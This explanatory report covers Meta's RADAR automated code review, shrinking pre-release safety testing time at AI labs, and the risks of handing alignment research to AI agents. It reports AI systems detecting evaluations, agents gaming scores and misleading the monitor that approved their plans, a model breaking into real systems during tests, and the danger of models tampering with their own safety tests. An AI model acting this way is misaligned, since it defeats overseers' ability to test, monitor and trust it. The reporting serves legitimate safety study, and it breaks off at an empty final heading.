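Meta has built RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without human review and sends the rest to people. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company wanted it. In one year, significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same kind of change, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as much code (2.06 × 1.51). Meta attributes over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

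Many of the changes that RADAR handles come from an AI agent that follows a saved prompt for a routine job, such as deleting unused code. Such a change goes through these steps:

1. RADAR looks at the prompt's record. In the past 60 days, changes made with it must have caused no production incidents (failures in live products), and people must rarely have rejected or reverted them. There is also a daily limit on changes from each prompt.
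2. Fixed rules exclude certain changes, including those to open-source code, to code covered by financial-reporting law, and to anything that requires an extra review.
3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. The change must normally rank among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the prompt has a strong safety record.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each part into safe or risky categories. Removing unused code is safe, while a possible bug or security flaw is risky. One risky sign sends the change to a person. Otherwise, the reviewer must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe.
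5. If the change also passes Meta's other automated checks, it is merged after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

The rules are stricter for code that people submit. By default, authors can merge only the safest 5% of changes before a colleague reviews them. If one of these changes passes a further check, nobody has to review it at all. Simple edits that follow fixed rules, such as reordering a list of imports, can skip the AI reviewer once someone has approved the type of edit.

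Each organization within Meta can set its own limits. One has relaxed them so far that it effectively skips the risk score for bot-written changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and these changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%," but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time.

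The low incident rate is less impressive than it looks, because RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents. Imagine that, with careful human review, 500 low-risk changes cause one incident and 500 high-risk changes cause 50. If RADAR took over the low-risk group and let through twice as many incidents as the human reviewers did, that group's incident rate would still be only a twenty-fifth of the high-risk group's.

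A fairer test would randomly assign some eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes randomly. Experts examined every incident that RADAR-reviewed changes caused and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That is reassuring, though people can easily misjudge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

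Meta also relaxed one of its risk limits from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and reports that safety didn't get worse. The paper doesn't give separate incident rates before and after the change, so it's hard to say how much risk this added.

RADAR's record is good evidence that a company can separate out a large number of safe changes, but it doesn't show that the remaining reviews become more careful. People are meant to spend the saved time on riskier changes, but the paper doesn't report whether they did, and it leaves the effects on backlogs and escaped errors to future research. The customer-support company that doubled its output also extended AI review to most of its PRs, and its median reviewer commented on no more PRs than before.

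### Should people still have to review every change?

Monperrus argues that mandatory human review should end for most code. He claims AI agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding bugs, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge, at lower cost. He also thinks human review of AI-written code gives false assurance, because reviewers can't realistically follow hundreds of plausible lines and end up approving whatever passes the tests. Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15% of their hours on review, and he believes this time is no longer worth spending on routine changes. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

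Monperrus's strongest point is about false assurance. At the company with the doubling goal, people silently approved about half of all PRs, and it's hard to know what those approvals were worth. His claim that AI can do the whole job has weaker support. He relies partly on agents' ability to fix reported bugs, but a reviewer has to notice bugs that nobody has reported. He concedes that the evidence on whether agents or people are better is indirect until someone compares them on the same known bugs.

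Yang and colleagues have since come close to such a comparison, and the results partly support him. Opus 5 found more of the known bugs than people had, and AI was better than people at catching severe ones. But people were better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, and they found some bugs that the AI missed. Yang and colleagues therefore still recommend human involvement. Pereira and colleagues also recommend it, and think AI reviewers shouldn't decide what gets merged.

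Houck objects that review, besides catching bugs, teaches junior engineers how experienced ones think and helps a team understand its own code. He writes that developers want AI to raise problems, but not to merge code or take final responsibility. Newman and colleagues found some support for his worry, since 62% of developers said their review conversations now felt less like mentoring. The developers were divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding the code.

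Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, agrees that these things matter but doubts that review is the best way to achieve them. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), she asks why a team should wait until the code is finished to discuss whether it was a good idea. She would rather have engineers design and program together, automate the routine checks, and review only the exceptions, such as a change to a sensitive security boundary. She also rejects using an AI agent to imitate the human reviewer, because this would speed up the old process without anyone asking what it was for.

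This is a good answer to Houck, but it saves less time than it might seem to. Two engineers who spend an hour on a design use two hours of working time, the same as five 24-minute reviews. That may be a better use of the time, since an early conversation can prevent a bad change from being written. Early conversations help less if AI agents produce dozens of changes a day that nobody discussed beforehand.

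Neither Monperrus nor Laycock wants to abolish human review, so both need a reliable way to find the changes that require it. Many companies don't seem to have one. Kerner reports that 68% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Only 22% said their organizations track the defects that reach production, and without that record it would be hard to tell whether changes that needed review were skipping it.

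## Are AI labs giving safety tests less time?

Some AI labs have given testers much less time than they used to, often days instead of weeks or months. But the record is incomplete, and automated tests can cover more in a day than testers could a few years ago. The evidence is better that the tests have become less informative, because models now pass many of them and can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

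### From a finished model to a release

Pre-release testing usually combines a lab's own tests with some by outsiders. Anthropic describes its process in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. (A system card is the report a lab publishes about a new model.) The main steps were:

1. Throughout training, Anthropic tested saved versions of the model. Some had no safeguards, so a refusal couldn't hide a dangerous ability.
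2. Specialist teams tested for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. They took into account the scores of every version, not just the final one.
3. Outside experts ran their own tests and commented on the results.
4. The specialist teams summarized their findings in a report, and another internal team criticized it.
5. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy decided which protections the model needed.

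OpenAI has a similar final step. According to its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and decided that neither model reached the "High" risk threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement.

The time between a model's final version and its release may understate how long a lab tested it, because testing can begin during training. Outside testers often start late, so they probably lose the most time when a lab brings a release forward.

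### The record of testing times

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models for other organizations, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and less than a week for o3.

Testers took two months to discover some of GPT-4's worrying abilities, and a one-week test might have missed them. But GPT-4's testers presumably spent part of that time working out how to test such a model, and today's testers don't start from scratch.

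Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI also pointed to its automated tools and its tests of nearly final models. Testing a nearly final model is a sensible way to save time, as long as the last changes don't add abilities or flaws that the tests would have caught.

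TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR's statement that it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. METR expected that o3 could do better if the testers put in more effort.

A tester who has time to try only the standard scaffold could badly underestimate a model. On one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one.

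OpenAI's testing times had probably shrunk well before o3. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites an earlier report that the safety team had little time to test GPT-4o in 2024, and that the company sent out launch party invitations before the tests. In February 2025, METR got an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

The complaints have since spread beyond OpenAI. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a 2026 commentary, criticizes Anthropic for releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days. In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

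These accounts measure different things, as the table shows. It also includes a case in which METR tested open models that anyone could download, and one in which it studied how labs use AI agents internally:

| Date | What people tested | Reported time | What the time refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | GPT-4 | Six months | Testing before release |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | "Little time" | The safety team's tests before release |
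| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | One week | METR's access before release |
| April 2025 | o3 | Less than a week | Some testers' access before release |
| 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen models | About one workday each | METR's effort to bring out each model's abilities |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Days | Outside testers' access, according to a commentator |
| February–March 2026 | AI agents inside four companies | Four weeks | METR's assessment period |
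| July 2026 | Models from unnamed labs | Days instead of weeks | Some testers' access before release |

The comparison between GPT-4 and o3 is the most direct because both models came from the same company and had the same kind of testing. But GPT-4 may have been an unusually slow release, and most of the people who described the change were anonymous. The record is decent evidence that some testers were given much less time, but it doesn't establish how much testing time the average model gets.

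### Where testers got more time

Some testers have had more time, and a few have recently gained much better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a four-week assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. Four weeks may be a short time to assess four companies, but no product launch set the deadline.

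On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors. It also gave them company computers and workspace, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Testers with this kind of access can prepare before a model is finished, which could matter more than a few extra days of testing at the end.

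Labs have also sometimes slowed down. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the delay of its Mythos model among the safety measures that cost the company money.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the measures on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them. And a delay improves testing only if testers can use the model in the meantime.

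### Can a shorter test be just as thorough?

A safety test can be finished in less time if it is automated and the tester has enough computing power. For example, running a model on 500 eight-hour tasks one after another would take more than five months, but 500 copies of the model running at the same time could finish them overnight.

Outside testers often can't do this. They told Axios that they frequently share one connection to the model with other groups, and that it has a usage cap. Suppose the cap allows 20 runs at a time. In five days, a tester can complete 300 eight-hour runs. If the model does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is

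$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$$

In 30 days, the tester could complete 1,800 runs, and the chance would rise to about 83%. If four groups split the cap evenly, each could complete only 75 runs in five days and would have a 7% chance. A lab could therefore make up for a short test by raising the cap.

Test results for one model can also be evidence about a later one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't go beyond the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model. If the stronger model can't do something dangerous, a weaker one probably can't either, so a shorter test may be enough. This argument works better for abilities than for behavior. A weaker model could still be more deceptive, for instance because of a mistake in its training.

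Good tests have become more expensive, too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his team to build a harder cybersecurity test, in which models must find serious unpublished flaws. He said doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, a test with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran it.

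More time doesn't help much when a model can detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, 10,000 ordinary runs reveal little more about its behavior elsewhere than 100 do. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and detect when someone is evaluating them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. Testers could use extra time to make their tests more realistic, but they would need to know which features let a model recognize a test.

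### Tests that models have outgrown

A thorough test also has to be hard enough. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of one Anthropic cybersecurity benchmark, and the company said its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in that area.

The model's scores also roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that the model had crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. The company therefore relied mainly on general impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None thought Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher or engineer with existing or near-term scaffolds, but some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones.

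In May, METR (2026) reviewed this argument as it appeared in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no." Giving the same 16 people another month to answer would have done little to fix these problems. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it had other evidence, including its own tests.

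Testers outside the lab face the same shortage of hard tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set chosen to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide that limit. Based partly on trends and limited information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

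METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit through testing alone. Testers have to do much of that work before a model arrives, so a longer testing period might come too late to help. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was becoming harder to measure how good models are at AI research.

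### When a model helps to test itself

The Opus 4.6 system card says Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's safety tests, analyze the results and "fix issues under time pressure." It warns that a misaligned model used this way could tamper with the tests. It says this wasn't a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals and had found no evidence of any.

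The card warns that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand." It presents this as a future risk and doesn't say that anyone had already done so.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical reading of the card, argues that Anthropic acknowledges this circularity without resolving it. The criticism is fair because a model could distort the search for dangerous goals. But an ordinary bug is more likely than sabotage. Suppose the testing software counts a lost connection as a failed task, so a model that solves 80% of its tasks appears to solve only 60%. The model might fix the bug correctly, or it might introduce another one that a tired engineer misses.

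Evidence about code review elsewhere in the labs is less direct. The first section described Anthropic's automated reviewer and the loose merge rules of Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, but neither account shows how carefully people check the code that runs safety tests.

Ordinary code review can affect a lab's safety even when the code has nothing to do with testing. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block harmful actions by models inside the company. If people approve pull requests without reading them, that protection weakens. The same report includes a review by Claude of the company's risk assessment. This could catch mistakes with little effort, but it isn't an independent check on Claude.

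An investigation at Anthropic shows how an automated check can fail when people are in a hurry. In the summer of 2026, the company searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

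That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering files for METR, and then found a fourth incident. It had happened in January with an early version of Opus 4.6, and the company had not identified it when the model came out the next month.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. One person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would need more than 380 working years to read them all. Automated review was the only practical way to check that many, but an outside request exposed the gap in the original search.

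These incidents also show that harm can occur before a release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could do damage then or during internal tests. Staff may also rely on a model long before its public release. In its August report, Anthropic described an unreleased model, Model 2, as "heavily used" inside the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

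### METR's October 2026 review

In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but it doubted much of the company's reasoning. METR was reviewing one part of Anthropic's 186-page August report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report also covers risks from automated research and from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had called the misalignment risk "very low" in February, but raised its rating to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents.

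In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the "low" risk rating, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company left out of the public version.

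Reassurance based on a model's weaknesses won't last. A model with bad goals may be harmless if it can't carry out a complicated plan, but a later model might be able to. Good monitoring could still help with that model, so it matters whether the risk is low because of the monitoring or because of the model's weaknesses.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR staff received in October. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and its feedback didn't change the conclusions, which makes the criticism easier to trust. But the review doesn't show that Anthropic spent too little time on its tests. The methods for measuring this kind of risk are still immature, as Cotra points out, so a slower report could have had many of the same weaknesses.

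METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15. In August, Anthropic had said they hadn't, though with less confidence than before.

Even with better access, METR couldn't publish everything it learned. In METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but other researchers can't fully check them.

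### Is competition or AI to blame?

Competition is the better-supported explanation for the early cuts in testing time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly also mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek. The testers may not have known exactly why managers chose a particular date, but the explanation is plausible and fits the timing. OpenAI reportedly rushed the tests of GPT-4o in 2024, before AI agents were writing much of the labs' code.

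AI tools may now do more to shorten safety testing. METR estimates that they have sped up Anthropic's research, which could bring new models to testers sooner. Automated tests can also make a short schedule easier to defend, as OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times report suggests. If so, competition gives a lab a reason to release sooner, and AI tools make that easier. This would fit the law of stretched systems, because the time saved by automation would go into faster releases instead of deeper testing.

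Some testing is short for other reasons. METR spent only about one workday bringing out the abilities of each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models in the table, less than it had spent on some earlier models. Anyone could already download these models, so a lab's release date can't explain the short test. Evaluators also have limited staff. A team with 40 weeks of work available in a year can spend ten weeks on each of four models, but little more than three on each of twelve.

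Labs give outsiders access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side," according to Chan. He thinks this also explains the short testing periods, limited connections and expensive benchmarks. Less competition might give a lab more time to test, but it wouldn't force the lab to give outsiders access.

Better records could help separate these causes. If competition is the main cause, testing should get shorter when a rival is about to release a model, even if the lab's tools haven't changed. If automation is, testing should get shorter as a lab automates more of the work, whatever its rivals are doing. To check this, researchers would need to know when testers got each model, how many hours they spent on it, and how much of the testing was automated. Public accounts are too scattered for that comparison.

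## What follows for labs that rely on automated alignment research?

Labs can already hand a good deal of alignment research to AI when they can test the results directly. When people have to judge the results by reading and thinking, faster research could make a lab more confident without making it more accurate. The size of this risk depends on how many wrong results reviewers accept, and labs don't seem to publish that figure.

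### The plan to have AI align its successors

Making a very capable AI safe may take an enormous amount of research, and human researchers are slow and few. In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research, and using it to help align more capable systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term for AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that anyone who could build a safe superintelligence could also build this simpler system, and would probably finish sooner with its help.

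*Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Carlsmith among those who have argued that alignment research needs help from AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, criticize the plan from inside the UK's AI Security Institute. They describe it roughly like this:

1. A lab builds AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and checks that they aren't scheming, meaning secretly working toward a hidden goal.
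2. The agents and human researchers study how to align the next, slightly more capable model.
3. The lab combines the findings into an overall estimate of the risk that the new model is scheming. If the risk is low enough, the new model joins the research on its own successor.
4. With each round, people hand over more of the work.

People could stay involved throughout the research. Carlsmith imagines a version in which they evaluate work as it appears but step in only when they find a problem. Slow readers would then not hold up the research, but acceptance would become the default, as it is for patent examiners, who granted more applications when they had less time.

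### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

Anthropic has tried parts of the plan. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described agents that tried to train ten known faults out of other AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and complying with disguised harmful requests.

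For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeated these steps:

1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper about the method before seeing any results.
2. It submitted its code to two AI monitors. One looked for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. The other checked that the paper described the code accurately.
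3. It trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly fallen.
5. The score and the code went onto a forum that all five agents could read.

The best-scoring method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also beat the untrained model in almost all of the audits, in which an AI holds a conversation meant to provoke bad behavior.

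These improvements are real but partial. In the sycophancy runs that tested parts of the set-up, the complete version closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the agents could try something, see the score and try again, while the people had one attempt. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a researcher cost $150.

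People chose the faults, built the benchmarks and wrote the rules, but AI models and other software did most of the checking after that. There were 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun. A final AI search through the agents' records found cheating in 39 cases (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. Most of these agents had rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans.

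Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so the count of 39 includes only cases that a copy of the same model recognized. As discussed in the section on automated reviewers, models may share blind spots, so that copy may have missed others. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

A smaller trial was closer to the actual plan because Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a model slightly more capable than itself, an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on audits covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet was working to raise the early version's audit scores, so the audits were no longer an independent test, and a high score might partly reflect training that suited these audits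 in particular.

### How the plan could go wrong

A lab could carry out this plan in good faith and still end up trusting a dangerous model. The argument has four premises:

1. AI multiplies the number of research claims.
2. Claims about alignment are harder to check than code.
3. A lab in a race turns extra speed into more output.
4. Errors may stay hidden until the lab relies on the model.

None of these requires deliberate deception by an AI. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and argue that honest agents could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment.

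### Does AI multiply research claims?

Automation clearly multiplies the number of attempts, as the 1,601 methods show. It also seems to speed up AI research more broadly. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. METR estimates that the company is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

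Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate of the speedup as 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. "About twice" is therefore a best guess about progress in making models more capable, and nobody has a comparable figure for alignment research.

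Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for roughly this situation. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. She thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

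Faster research is only useful if someone picks good experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI always wrote and ran the code. Each of the eight open-ended AI research tasks had a limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison.

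Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching the same score as the experts in less than half the computing time. That made it 2.3 times as efficient, though the 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

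The models also had a weakness that matters a lot for review. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and a researcher who works this way will report some lucky runs as discoveries. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

The more methods an agent tries, the more luck inflates the best score. Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods, and random variation typically shifts each score by 3 points. The best score will then be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this bias affects their comparison with human researchers, because the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. A fresh test of the winner mostly removes the bias, so the benchmark the agents never saw is better evidence than the leaderboard.

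### Are alignment claims harder to check than code?

Some are, and others are about as easy. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds, according to how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like this.
- In "normal science," people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether the math is right.
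- In "conceptual research," experiments and proofs can't settle the matter, so people mostly have to think about it. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are typical examples.

He classes a lot of alignment research as normal science, where people have a good record of finding out who was right. The conceptual part is harder to settle. A lab can measure how often a model lies in a test, but someone still has to decide what that result implies about a more capable model with real power.

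Bowkis and colleagues are particularly worried about how labs combine evidence. Suppose a lab initially sees a 50% chance that its new model is scheming, and ten papers then each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1% (1 in 1,025). But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, so that together they are worth only as much as one, the chance falls only to 33%. A lab that treated them as independent would then underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were correct as far as it goes.

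They also expect people to have more trouble finding an AI's errors than a human researcher's. Training rewards AI for work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones people overlook. AI can also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can infer that it is being tested. And the volume of work may pressure reviewers to read quickly.

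These are mostly arguments rather than measurements, but some evidence supports them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, a problem that mimics people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. Some agents found ways around this restriction. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. Others worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, even though the task had a single clear measure of success and they had tried hard to make it resistant to cheating.

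AI can't yet fill this gap. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether research agents can locate such tricks, and finds that current agents can't do it well enough.

Experts also disagree about what good alignment research looks like. Anthropic built a set of 92 comparisons between research proposals, choosing cases where safety researchers tended to agree. It estimates that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It's hard to say how many wrong proposals a reviewer accepts when nearly a quarter of expert judgments are expected to differ from the answer key.

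### What hurried review does to 1,000 results

Suppose agents propose 1,000 results, of which only 5% are right. Reviewers accept 90% of the right ones. When they have enough time, they wrongly accept 5% of the others, and when they hurry, they wrongly accept 15%. These are invented numbers, but they show how much depends on wrong acceptances:

| | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted (of 50) | 45 | 45 |
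| Wrong results accepted (of 950) | about 48 | about 143 |
| All accepted results | about 93 | about 188 |
| Share of accepted results that are right | 49% | 24% |

In general, if $p$ is the share of proposed results that are right, and reviewers accept a share $a$ of the right ones and $b$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{share of accepted results that are right} = \frac{p \cdot a}{p \cdot a + (1-p) \cdot b}$$

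The hurried reviewers still reject 85% of wrong results, so they might seem fairly strict. But the number of accepted results has doubled, so a lab that measured progress by that number would think its alignment research was going twice as fast, even though it had learned nothing more.

The result depends heavily on how good the proposals are. If half of them are right, 95% of the results that pass careful review are right, compared with 86% for hurried review, which is a much smaller problem. Better AI researchers would therefore help even if nobody reviewed their work more carefully. The 5% figure is probably too pessimistic for a direct test on a benchmark. It seems more plausible for ambitious claims, such as a method that is meant to keep working on much more capable models.

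### Will labs use the extra speed to check more?

AI tools don't have to make safety review less rigorous, since labs could also use them to check more. Code review became stricter on average at hundreds of firms that adopted AI agents. But some outside testers of AI models now get days instead of weeks to do their testing, and competition between labs is a likely reason.

The labs' intentions are better documented than their behavior. Wen and colleagues want AI to take over well-specified problems so that people can work on vaguer ones that need human judgment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says evaluation could replace coming up with ideas as the main bottleneck. If so, labs would have good reason to assign more people to evaluation, but neither account reports how many hours the researchers saved or what they did with them.

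Safety testing could also fall behind even if a lab cuts no checks. Chen and colleagues point out that their experiments took 30 minutes each, while more serious failures may appear only when an agent has worked for days. Suppose a proper test of such a failure takes two months. A lab that releases a new model every six months can run three rounds of tests, each building on the last, but if AI lets it release one every three months, it can finish only one round. Carlsmith takes this kind of problem very seriously and says labs may need to hold back on capabilities to give alignment research enough time, even if AI does the research.

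The premise about racing labs is plausible but unproven. It would be less plausible if a lab published figures showing the hours it spends on checking had grown as fast as its research output.

### Would anyone notice the errors in time?

In most sciences, researchers eventually find and correct wrong ideas. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory, and nobody was harmed in the meantime. Alignment researchers may not find their mistakes in time, because a lab that wrongly believes its model is safe may give it real power before anyone discovers the error.

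Researchers do catch many errors earlier, though. On small models, Wen and colleagues' agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. This took five days and cost about $18,000. Two researchers had spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23%. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it made no clear difference. They learned that the method had limits without causing any harm. Bowkis and colleagues also concede that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down what they intend to do or deceive people in obvious ways.

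The worst case is an error that shows up only in a more capable model. Success with weaker models would then give a lab false confidence. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that the handover to AI researchers might seem fine at first and that people could easily become complacent. This resembles the gradual drift Rasmussen described.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

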